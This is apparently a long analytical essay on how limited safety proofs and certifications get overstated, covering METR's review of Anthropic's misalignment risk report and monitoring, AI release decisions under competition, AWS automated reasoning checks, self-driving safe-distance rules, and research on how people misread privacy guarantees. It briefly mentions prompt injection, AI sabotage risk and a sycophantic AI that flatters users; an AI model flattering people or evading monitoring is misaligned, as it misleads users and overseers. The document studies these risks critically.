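A company's conclusion about risk can also be correct even when its reasoning is flawed. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

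Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows developers to rely on limited capability, and expects that early arguments against the risk of sabotage by AI systems may depend heavily on what the systems cannot yet do. Limited capability stops offering protection once a model becomes more capable, whereas good safeguards might keep working for longer. A manager who attributed the low risk to the safeguards would therefore be too confident about a more capable successor. The engineers on Ariane 5 made a similar mistake when they assumed the software was sound because it had been safe on the old rocket's flight path.

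METR's review concerned misalignment, so it provides little evidence about whether Fable's safeguards against human misuse are adequate. The review is also one group's judgement, though METR had seen evidence that the public had not.

### Competition as the alternative explanation

A company under pressure from its rivals might release a model whether or not it had good safeguards, and then cite the safeguards as its reason. In the calculation above, p would then be low, and the safeguards would reduce risk rather than raise it.

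Organisations also cut precautions without any safety assurance to encourage them. Kroll and colleagues describe how the US Navy, under Cold War pressure to return the submarine *Scorpion* to service quickly, removed safety-critical work from its planned overhaul. The submarine was later lost. Kroll and colleagues see a similar culture of constant rush in AI, where developers fear falling behind their competitors.

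The AI developers' own rules also take competition into account. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, and now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

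Under its current policy, if Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable AI, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches their protections. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. The same safeguards could therefore lead to different decisions depending on how far ahead the company is.

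Yet competition alone cannot easily explain these decisions. A company that cared only about its rivals would have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and would have had no reason to offer one model in two versions with different access. With the same priorities, OpenAI would not have interrupted its training in August. Other motives may have contributed, including government pressure and a shortage of computing capacity, which Anthropic cited when it limited Fable 5 on subscription plans. Still, the simplest reading is that competition makes developers want to release a model, and safeguards influence when they release it and to whom. If so, an assurance could bring a release forward by several months even if the model would eventually have been released without it.

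### Records that would separate the two explanations

Public announcements are poor evidence of a company's motives, because citing safeguards makes a company look better than admitting that its rivals are catching up. Records from before a decision would be more informative, particularly if the company did not write them for publication.

| Record | If the assurance mattered | If competition decided |
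|---|---|---|
| Release plans from before the safety results | The date moves when the results arrive early or late | The date stays the same whatever the results |
| Decisions after a safeguard fails a test | The company delays or restricts access | The company goes ahead and relaxes its requirement |
| Timing of rivals' releases | It has little relation to the company's own dates | The company releases soon after its rivals |
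| Risk assessments for the board | They argue that the model itself is safe enough | They argue that rivals' models are as dangerous |
| Staffing for checks after an assurance | It falls where the assurance applies | It falls wherever deadlines are tight |

Anthropic's policy could produce some of this evidence. If the company considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little, it must publish how it compares with competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report. But the company decides whether these conditions apply, and it may redact the public version. It must disclose that it has made redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text, so many people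 could recognize a misleading account.

Studying the effects of proofs themselves requires a different kind of record. A grid company could log the date of and reason for every request to use a controller outside its stated range, every change to its spare capacity, and every cut in its voltage studies. Researchers could then compare companies that installed the same controller but received its proof at different times. Transmission operators seldom compete directly for customers, so competition would be an unlikely explanation if they reduced their margins soon after the proof arrived.

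## Claims of proven safety made to buyers, regulators and the public

Most people who rely on a safety proof will never read it or see the company's records of why a system went into use. They will decide whether to buy, license or ride in the system based on a press release, product page, certificate or headline. These descriptions can mislead them even when the proof is correct.

### Safety-washing and a test for it

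The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. One person who worked in AI ethics remembers hearing it often in 2018, and it became common among AI safety researchers from 2022. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used it to mean misrepresenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They scored 26 chat models on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared these capability scores with the models' results on safety tests. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, had a 79 per cent correlation with the capability scores. A company could therefore report progress on "alignment" just by training a larger model.

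This method doesn't carry over to proofs, which have no score to correlate with anything. *Safety Washing* has since used the term more broadly, for any systematic overestimate of a language model's safety by current evaluations. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a forum post, objected that the charge is harder to establish than greenwashing, because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety.

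A proof has a precisely stated conclusion, which makes it easier to judge whether a claim based on it is misleading. The claim is misleading if it leads its audience to believe something about the whole system that the proof does not support. For example, a company may announce that it has proved a limit on the current in one power line. The claim is honest and narrow if grid operators understand that it applies only to that line. But if the same announcement persuades a town council that the grid cannot fail, it has misled the council, even though every word was true and nobody intended to deceive.

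The only way to establish what an audience believes about a safety claim is to ask it. Documents still provide some evidence, because they show whether readers could have learned what was proved, under what conditions, and what was excluded. Cryspen's promotion of libcrux disclosed the exclusions poorly, since users had to inspect build settings to find out which modules nobody had checked.

### The wording of two research agendas

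The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials from 11 countries. It describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems will behave. It also distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. These passages alone would give a policymaker a fairly accurate idea of what a proof can do.

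*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is less careful. It says formal verification guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended", and that certain security properties hold "under all possible conditions". The first claim confuses verification with validation, since a system can match its specification exactly and still do something nobody intended. The second is true only of conditions included in the model, and SafeJIT's model left out the instruction cache.

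Gekker and colleagues write a few lines later that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks, and the projects they propose are suitably narrow. One would prove that an AI agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data to outside networks. Someone who reads the whole section should therefore end up with roughly the right belief, but someone who stops at the opening definition may not. Gekker and colleagues recommend proofs partly because AI agents will soon be too numerous and fast for people to watch, so a reader who took "all possible conditions" literally might see no reason to watch the agents at all.

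One of the paper's authors co-founded a start-up that sells oversight tools for AI agents and could benefit if organisations adopted this recommendation. The paper discloses this and went through independent review at RAND, a research organisation.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product that applies formal verification to chatbots' answers. A customer supplies a policy, such as its rules on staff leave, in a form that software can reason about. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks*, the software translates an answer into an "if/then" statement and checks whether that statement follows from the policy.

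Suppose the policy gives staff parental leave after twelve months of service. An employee writes that she joined "last March", and the chatbot replies that she qualifies. If the software translates "last March" as twenty months ago when she meant eight, the answer will pass the logical check but be wrong. It will also be wrong if the company has changed its rules without updating the policy. The proof covers only the step from the translated facts and rules to the conclusion, so the translation and the rules themselves lie outside its verification boundary.

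AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) announced a trial version and promised "a verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate. At the full launch, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offered "provable assurance" in detecting false answers and up to 99 per cent accuracy at detecting correct ones. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99 per cent figure and recommended the product to finance, healthcare and legal firms.

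The percentage is hard to reconcile with the word "proof", because a product that proved answers accurate would have no error rate. "Up to 99 per cent" is also an upper limit on its performance, whereas a buyer who wants a guarantee needs a lower limit. Suppose a chatbot gives 9,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, and the check judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will approve 8,910 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about one approved answer in 900 is wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy, it will approve 8,100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, or one wrong answer in 82. Both would be large improvements on the unchecked rate of one in ten, but approval would still not prove that an answer is accurate.

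AWS's documentation is much more precise. Automated Reasoning checks only report their findings, and the customer's own program has to decide whether to block an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also states that the checks do not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to manipulate the model. AWS adds in an article for financial firms that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and is unsuitable for subjective decisions.

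An engineer who installs the product will probably learn all this, but the manager who approves the purchase may know only the announcement. That manager could easily believe that the product proves medical or legal answers true and stops false ones. AWS did disclose in the 2024 announcement, two sentences after promising proof, that the product checks answers against policies written by experts. But AWS could easily have promised a proof that the answer follows from the customer's rules, which would have been true and still impressive.

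### A safe distance between two cars

In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel had just bought, published a set of rules for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give a good argument against relying on road tests alone. To show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software. They therefore wanted rules whose safety they could prove.

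The simplest rule is to keep a safe distance from the car in front, enough to stop in time if it suddenly brakes. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front one. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and may accelerate by up to a in the meantime. It then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

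Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate the safe following distance for two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 0.3g, and then brakes at 0.6g or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The front car brakes at no more than 1.0g. This gives a distance of 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.

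The proof works by induction from one safe moment to the next. A car that has not yet started is safe. If the distance later becomes too short, the rear car has time ρ to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for the rear car to do this without a collision, and the same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to check the rules for motion along a lane and prove that cars obeying them do not collide.

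These proofs depend on assumptions about how other vehicles behave. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, points out that nobody can guarantee future safety without them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, the proof "breaks" and there might be an accident. The rules also cover only the car's decisions. Errors in perception need a separate statistical argument, which relies partly on independent sensor systems.

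The choice of assumptions changes the distance a great deal:

| Front car's braking | Rear car's braking | Safe distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7g | At least 0.6g | 26.9 m |
| At most 1.0g | At least 0.6g | 40.5 m |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | At least 0.6g | 72.4 m |
| At most 1.0g | At least 0.05g (on ice) | 695 m |

If a carmaker chose the first row and the front car then braked at 1.0g, the rear car could hit it at about 46 km/h. Yet a carmaker has reason to choose a low value for B, because long gaps slow traffic and encourage other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these numbers.

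### "No matter what action is taken by other vehicles"

Intel announced the work in October 2017 as a "formula to prove safety of autonomous vehicles". It described a safe state in which such a car could not be the cause of an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles". This claim is about blame, so it is compatible with the paper's warning about hard braking. A driver who brakes harder than the model's limit, B, has broken its rules, so under the model that driver is responsible if the self-driving car hits them from behind.

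This can happen on real roads. *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a set of slides by the Intel engineer Weast, lists the hardest braking of several cars, from 8.19 metres per second squared for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57, or about 1.28g, for a 2018 Porsche. If a self-driving car followed that Porsche at 90 km/h and stayed 40.5 metres behind, as the formula requires when B is 1.0g, it could hit the Porsche at about 33 km/h, and the Porsche driver would be at fault under the model's rules.

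Intel stated plainly that it was offering a rule for assigning blame, which is useful to insurers and courts. Passengers, however, mostly want to know how likely they are to crash. In 2017 the magazine FutureFive ran text taken largely from Intel's announcement under the headline *Intel proves that autonomous vehicles are safe*. No proof supported that claim about the whole car. Intel did not write the headline, but its release spoke of proving "the safety of autonomous vehicles", which makes this mistake easy.

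Regulators were an intended audience from the start. In *Self-driving cars, automatic drive*, an article for general readers, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz proposed that regulators use the model to define fault, then base insurance policy and driving laws on those definitions. Calcalist's *Intel Unveils Model for Safe Driverless Cars* reported that Shashua had said a month earlier that Mobileye needed Intel's lobbying power to sway American regulators. Weast's slides later presented the rules to regulators as an objective benchmark of safety performance, though many pages are about the question of what a car can reasonably assume about others.

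That openness counts in the company's favour. A regulator who read the paper or saw the slides would know that someone had to choose B, and that regulators were invited to do so. The danger is in treating a finding about fault as a crash rate. If a regulator set B at 0.7g and judged self-driving cars only by the accidents they caused, their record would omit every crash into a car that braked harder than 0.7g.

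In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the kinds of assumption that such models should make about other road users but does not set their values. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) wrote in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that the question of how safe is safe enough "remains unsettled".

### Ice, hills and a slow lorry

Intel paid for the critique by Koopman and colleagues, and Weast co-wrote it, so the company supported the correction of its own claim. Koopman and colleagues confirmed the distance formula for common situations but found a case it gets wrong. Suppose a car that can brake by at least 0.6g follows a lorry that can manage only 0.3g, both at 90 km/h. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would stop well short of where the lorry stops. But during the half-second before the car responds, it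 may still be accelerating while the lorry slows, so it can hit the lorry before its better brakes take effect. The corrected distance is 2.2 metres.

The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one. The mathematics was correct under that assumption, but anyone who applied the formula to every pair of vehicles would have used it, without noticing, in cases the proof did not cover.

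Physical conditions cause larger problems. A car's braking depends on its tyres, the slope, the curve of the road and the surface under each wheel, and some of these can change during an emergency stop. Koopman and colleagues imagine a car that starts down into a steep valley on dry tarmac and then hits ice. The car ahead has already slid through the bottom and up the other side, and it now slides back down into the first car. No reasonable following distance prevents this crash. A rule that allowed for such cases everywhere would require gaps of most of a kilometre even on a summer day, which nobody would want.

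They propose dividing driving conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own proof and its own safe distance. The remaining uncertainty, which they acknowledge, is whether the car has correctly identified its domain. This is one form of q, the chance that the proof's assumptions are false, but engineers can estimate it and regulators can ask about it. A company using this approach could say that its car keeps a proven distance on dry roads and judges the state of the road correctly a stated share of the time, which is a better claim than "proven safe" or a distance without conditions.

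### Whether advocates of provable safety claim too much

Researchers have had a similar argument about guaranteed safety for AI in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro titled their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. Andrew Dickson, whose criticism Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects that most advocates offer no estimates of failure rates and believe that proofs can effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world. He contrasts this with the Perseverance rover's Mars lander, whose engineers proved that the onboard software would run as designed but did not prove anything about the landing itself.

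Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification and wants it in the mix of safety methods, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". He thinks a proof relative to a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

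Ammann replies that Dickson offers a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. A proof can also put a limit on a probability, as in the grid example. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate will approach the right value if a computer runs long enough, so the estimate may still be wrong at any given moment. The approach does not promise "100% safety". Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them.

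This is a good defence of the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, which allows for probabilities and monitoring, but a less convincing defence of the word "guarantee". If the word can mean anything from "never" to "probably right eventually", people outside the field will tend to hear the strongest meaning. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on such methods, suggested that "guaranteed safe AI" is a misnomer if the methods are just one imperfect layer of protection among several.

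The disagreement over DNA shows how people can take a safety claim more broadly than it was meant. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that prove the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they had instead proposed that a safety board list the permitted sequences, and that the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. Proving this is an ordinary problem in secure engineering, but it doesn't show whether the board chose well.

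Ammann describes a more ambitious check, which would model whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, Ammann writes, the virus isn't virulent. Even a perfect proof would cover only infection of human cells, not, for example, a sequence that makes a poison or attacks crops. A headline writer could truthfully report any of these proofs as "proof" about dangerous DNA, and most readers would assume it covered every kind of dangerous DNA.

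In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI when arguing that guarantees are important. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. Under the test for safety-washing, the problem remains even then, because a minister who hears both arguments may conclude that guarantees for advanced AI are feasible, which neither speaker argued.

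Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole programme "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration. Others thought this unfair because the founding paper was less than a year old. AI has since made proofs about software far easier to produce, as the work on Signal's library shows, so the charge no longer fits that part of the programme. The charge is harder to dismiss for AI systems that act in the physical world, where ARIA cancelled its planned funding round.

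### A safety case for an old aircraft

Sometimes an organisation makes the misleading claim to itself. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The *Singapore Consensus* expects proofs to provide evidence for safety cases about AI.

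Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated the fire for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to find the design flaws behind it. But the people who prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

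Each person in the chain claimed slightly more than the evidence supported. The analysts had examined some of the hazards, the managers heard that the task was complete, and the RAF concluded that the fleet had an adequate safety case. A proof could easily be overstated in the same way. An engineer might prove a limit on one line's current, a consultant might record the controller as verified, and a director might report that the controller is safe.

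Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short, so that people would look for dangers instead of collecting reassurance. His inquiry was very thorough, but it covered a single disaster, so it does not show how often safety cases go wrong. A machine-checked proof would have made unproved conditions harder to hide, because a proof tool flags them unless someone sets it to skip the check.

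### Privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy policies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared certified sites with others, using ratings from a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the rest (5.4 per cent against 2.5 per cent).

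Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which occurs when the people who most want something are the ones a seller should worry about. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a famous one does. TRUSTe set modest requirements and had little reason to refuse sites, since its income came from those it certified. Seals from BBBOnline, a stricter scheme, did not show adverse selection. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out over 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. The company settled, and the order became final in 2015.

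Edelman's figures show that sites with a certificate for a narrow property can be worse in other respects than sites without one. They do not show that the seal made any site behave worse, or how many visitors it fooled. Proofs used to avoid this problem because they were so expensive that few companies could obtain one just for show, but AI is removing that protection. If a proof of some trivial property takes a few hours of computing, companies with weak safety records will have the most to gain from advertising one.

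### Shields against liability

A certificate is even more valuable if it protects its holder in court. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI systems, and that certified developers receive legal protection when sued over injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. Supporters of such schemes argue that developers will invest more in safety if they know what the law requires. Critics worry that injured people will lose a legal remedy, and that developers will look for the most lenient certifier, as dubious websites did with privacy seals.

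The SAFETY Act, an American law passed in 2002, already works in a similar way for anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security concludes that a product performs as intended, meets its specifications and is safe for its intended use, the seller gains a strong defence against lawsuits. The defence covers only claims arising from an act of terrorism, so a maker of airport scanners could not use it if a scanner injured a passenger in an ordinary accident.

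The same limit would make sense for legal protection based on a proof. In the grid example, overloads make up a fifth of the blackout risk. Protecting the grid company from claims over overloads within the proof's stated conditions would block few claims, because those overloads should be rare. Protecting it from claims over all blackouts would also cover the other four fifths of the risk and weaken its financial reasons to prevent those blackouts. This would be worse than ordinary spillover, because the company would have a reason to neglect voltage even if every employee understood the proof. RSS could have a similar effect if a law adopted its definition of fault, since carmakers would then pay less for crashes outside the model's assumptions.

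### Rulings on automation and accuracy

Regulators have begun to penalise claims about AI and automation that go beyond the evidence. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since both systems need constant supervision. The judge found the names misleading even though Tesla's manuals told drivers to stay attentive. The department delayed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to give the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had done so and would avoid the suspension. Tesla went to court the same month to have the finding overturned.

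Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a system for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, the kind of figure that accompanies guarantees. The attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement announced in September 2024, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain to customers what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

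The other settlement, with Workado, involved a claim that went beyond its domain. The company advertised a tool that it said could recognise AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. According to the FTC, Workado had built the tool mainly on academic writing, and it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. That December it cancelled a separate AI order against Rytr, but that case concerned a tool that could write fake reviews, not a false claim of accuracy.

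In each of these cases, officials compared what customers were likely to believe with what the company could support, which is close to the test for safety-washing. None of the companies had a mathematical proof. A company with one could use it to defend a claim about the property proved, but would need other evidence for a slogan like "mathematically proven safe". It is uncertain how far courts would agree, because Pieces and Workado both settled and Tesla's challenge came after the regulator had accepted its changes.

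## How people understand a limited guarantee and how to state one

Researchers have rarely asked people what they think a safety proof means, but they have often asked about differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau use to protect personal data. Differential privacy makes any result of an analysis almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), so a smaller ε means more privacy.

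Like a safety proof, the guarantee of differential privacy has a boundary that isn't clear from its name. In the central version, an organisation stores everyone's real data and adds random noise only to the statistics it publishes, so a hacker who breaks into its database can read the real data. In the local version, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, so the organisation never holds the real data.

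### What people think the guarantee covers

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and reduced them to six typical ones. They then asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine that someone wanted their salary details or medical records. Each person read one of the six descriptions, or none, and judged whether hackers, the police and others could get the information.

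A description that called differential privacy the "gold standard" without giving details nearly doubled the odds that people thought their data were safe from hackers. A description that put the risk to individuals at almost zero multiplied those odds by 2.6. That belief is wrong for the central version of differential privacy, and these descriptions, like most published ones, did not specify the version. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people see stopping hackers as one of the main purposes of any privacy technology. A town council told that a grid controller is "proven safe" may likewise assume that the proof rules out blackouts, because that is what the council worries about.

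People can misread a guarantee even when a diagram shows its limits. In interviews for *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) showed four people diagrams of the central version of differential privacy, with hackers on the unprotected side of a barrier. Two of the four still said the barrier would keep hackers out. Similarly, some users of Google's Chrome browser thought its lock icon meant that a website was safe, when it showed only that the connection to the website was secure. Google has since moved away from the icon.

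The same researchers got better results with a label modelled on food nutrition labels, which they tested in a survey of 698 people. The label showed whether each of five groups, such as hackers and the organisation's own employees, could see a person's data. People who saw it answered about one more question in five correctly than people who read the best explanation from earlier research, while new text-only explanations brought no significant improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the label listed the facts the questions asked about, which made the test easy. But the result also suggests that writers should state any limit readers need to know.

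In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of trusted execution environments on 966 people. These environments are sealed-off parts of a computer that protect data while a program uses it. The best explanations avoided technical terms and named specific attacks that the technology prevents. People usually answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer, but struggled when they had to infer it. A lay reader who is told that a proof covers the current in a power line is therefore unlikely to realize that it leaves out voltage.

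Asking readers whether they have understood is a poor way to find out if they have. In the survey of 698 people, the correlation between how well people thought they understood and how well they answered the questions was 0.085, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. One explanation made people feel better informed without improving their answers. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), 46 people read how an app protected their privacy. Although 85 per cent said they possibly or definitely understood it, only 63 per cent got more than half of the questions right.

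### Explaining how strong a guarantee is

*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that telling people a system is differentially private is meaningless without giving ε, which can range from zero (perfect privacy) to infinity (no privacy). However, most people can't interpret ε on its own either. Calling a controller "formally verified" is similarly meaningless without naming the property that was verified.

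Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, converted it into the odds of a bad outcome. They asked 963 people to imagine an employee who wants to give a manager a bad review and fears retaliation. The manager knows that everyone else will give a good one, and receives only the number of bad reviews with random noise added. The true number is 1 if the employee takes part and 0 otherwise, so the manager's best strategy is to suspect the employee whenever the reported number is above one half. With the noise they used, the probability of suspicion is

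½ · exp(−ε/2) if the employee stays out, and 1 − ½ · exp(−ε/2) if the employee takes part

At ε = 0.5, the manager will suspect the employee in 39 cases out of 100 if the employee stays out and in 61 if the employee takes part. At ε = 4, the figures are 7 and 93. On a two-question test, people given these pairs of numbers, with or without a picture, scored 0.57 to 0.71 points higher than people shown five examples of the noisy report for each choice.

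People understood the examples least, yet the examples persuaded the most people to take part. Compared with an existing explanation that left out ε, the examples nearly quadrupled the odds of sharing, while the explanation that stated the odds in text multiplied the odds of sharing by about 2.5. A company that chose the wording that won over the most customers could therefore end up with the wording they understood least. People were still, sensibly, less willing to share when the protection was weaker.

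### Whether a misunderstanding changes what people do

The choice in that experiment was hypothetical. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, led 308 people to believe they were deciding whether to upload their real browsing history. The researchers said they would protect it by randomly changing 1, 25 or 49 per cent of the entries. Changing 1 per cent protects almost nothing. Some people read an explanation that made the strength of the protection clear, and others read text from Uber or Apple that did not.

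Neither the strength of the protection nor the explanation had a significant effect on sharing. About 76 per cent of people did not change their answer after reading about the protection, often because they trusted the researchers or felt they had nothing to hide. The experiment had about 34 people in each of nine combinations, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but a larger repeat did not find one either. Cummings and colleagues also found that the six descriptions they tested changed what people believed but not how willing they were to share. McCall and colleagues found little effect on willingness to use the protected technology.

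Nanayakkara and colleagues probably got a different result because their story gave people a definite reason to worry. More than three quarters said they were worried that the manager would retaliate. This matters for safety proofs because a grid company's staff are in a similar position, where the chance of an overload directly affects their decision about how much spare capacity to keep. The privacy studies give good evidence that people read too much into a guarantee, but only weak and mixed evidence that they take more risk as a result.

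One experiment did tell people about a proof. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Each person had either a human adviser, an automated adviser with no further information, an automated adviser certified by an agency, or an automated adviser with a formal proof that it took their preferences into account. The proof had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the adviser, but the median investment with the adviser that had the proof was €65,000, compared with €50,000.

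If real, that would be a 30 per cent increase in exposure. The evidence for it is slight. Tausch and colleagues present it only as a description of their data, and the paper's summary gives the whole inheritance as €10,000, which can't be right. The proof gave investors no reason to expect a profit, but it would help cautious people who feared the adviser might ignore their wishes, so some of them could reasonably have invested more. The paper describes verification as offering "an absolute level of reliability", without limiting this to the property proved.

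### Labels and names

Labels can also change opinions without changing behaviour much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with them. Labels that disclosed this lowered trust by a small amount, 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to stop the system's advice from swaying people. A study of proofs should therefore record what people do as well as what they say about trust.

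Research on whether approving labels increase trust is inconsistent. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which AI labels increased trust and another in which they did not. One proposed explanation is that labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and make little difference to systems that people already strongly trust or distrust. Who gives the assurance may also matter. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), polling suggests that Americans prefer assessments by independent experts to companies' assessments of their own AI systems, and even to direct government testing. This is a reason to state who checked a proof, although an independent name, like a privacy seal, can inspire more confidence than the check deserves.

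Even a product's name can suggest how far its domain extends. In *What's in a Name?*, Teoh (2020) gave about 2,000 American drivers only the names of partial automation systems and asked what would be safe to do while using them. About 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other four names. Those four included Cadillac's "Super Cruise", the only system in the survey then designed for hands-free driving.

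Some drivers may have been recalling news reports about Autopilot. Singer and Jenness (2020) avoided this problem in an experiment for the AAA Foundation by inventing two names for the same system. They told some people about the benefits of "AutonoDrive" and others about the limits of "DriveAssist", and the first group was more likely to overestimate what the car could do. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts of one system can leave people with different ideas of its limits. It doesn't show how much the name contributed, because the name and the training changed together.

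### Two good scope statements

Some recent verification papers state their limits well. One is *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which AI agents prove that widely used programs cannot crash. The proofs show that for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without memory errors, however the modelled operating system responds. The size limit is explicit, so readers can tell that an 80-megabyte file is outside the domain. The guarantee holds in practice only if three things are right: the statement being proved, the model of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker together with the computer it runs on.

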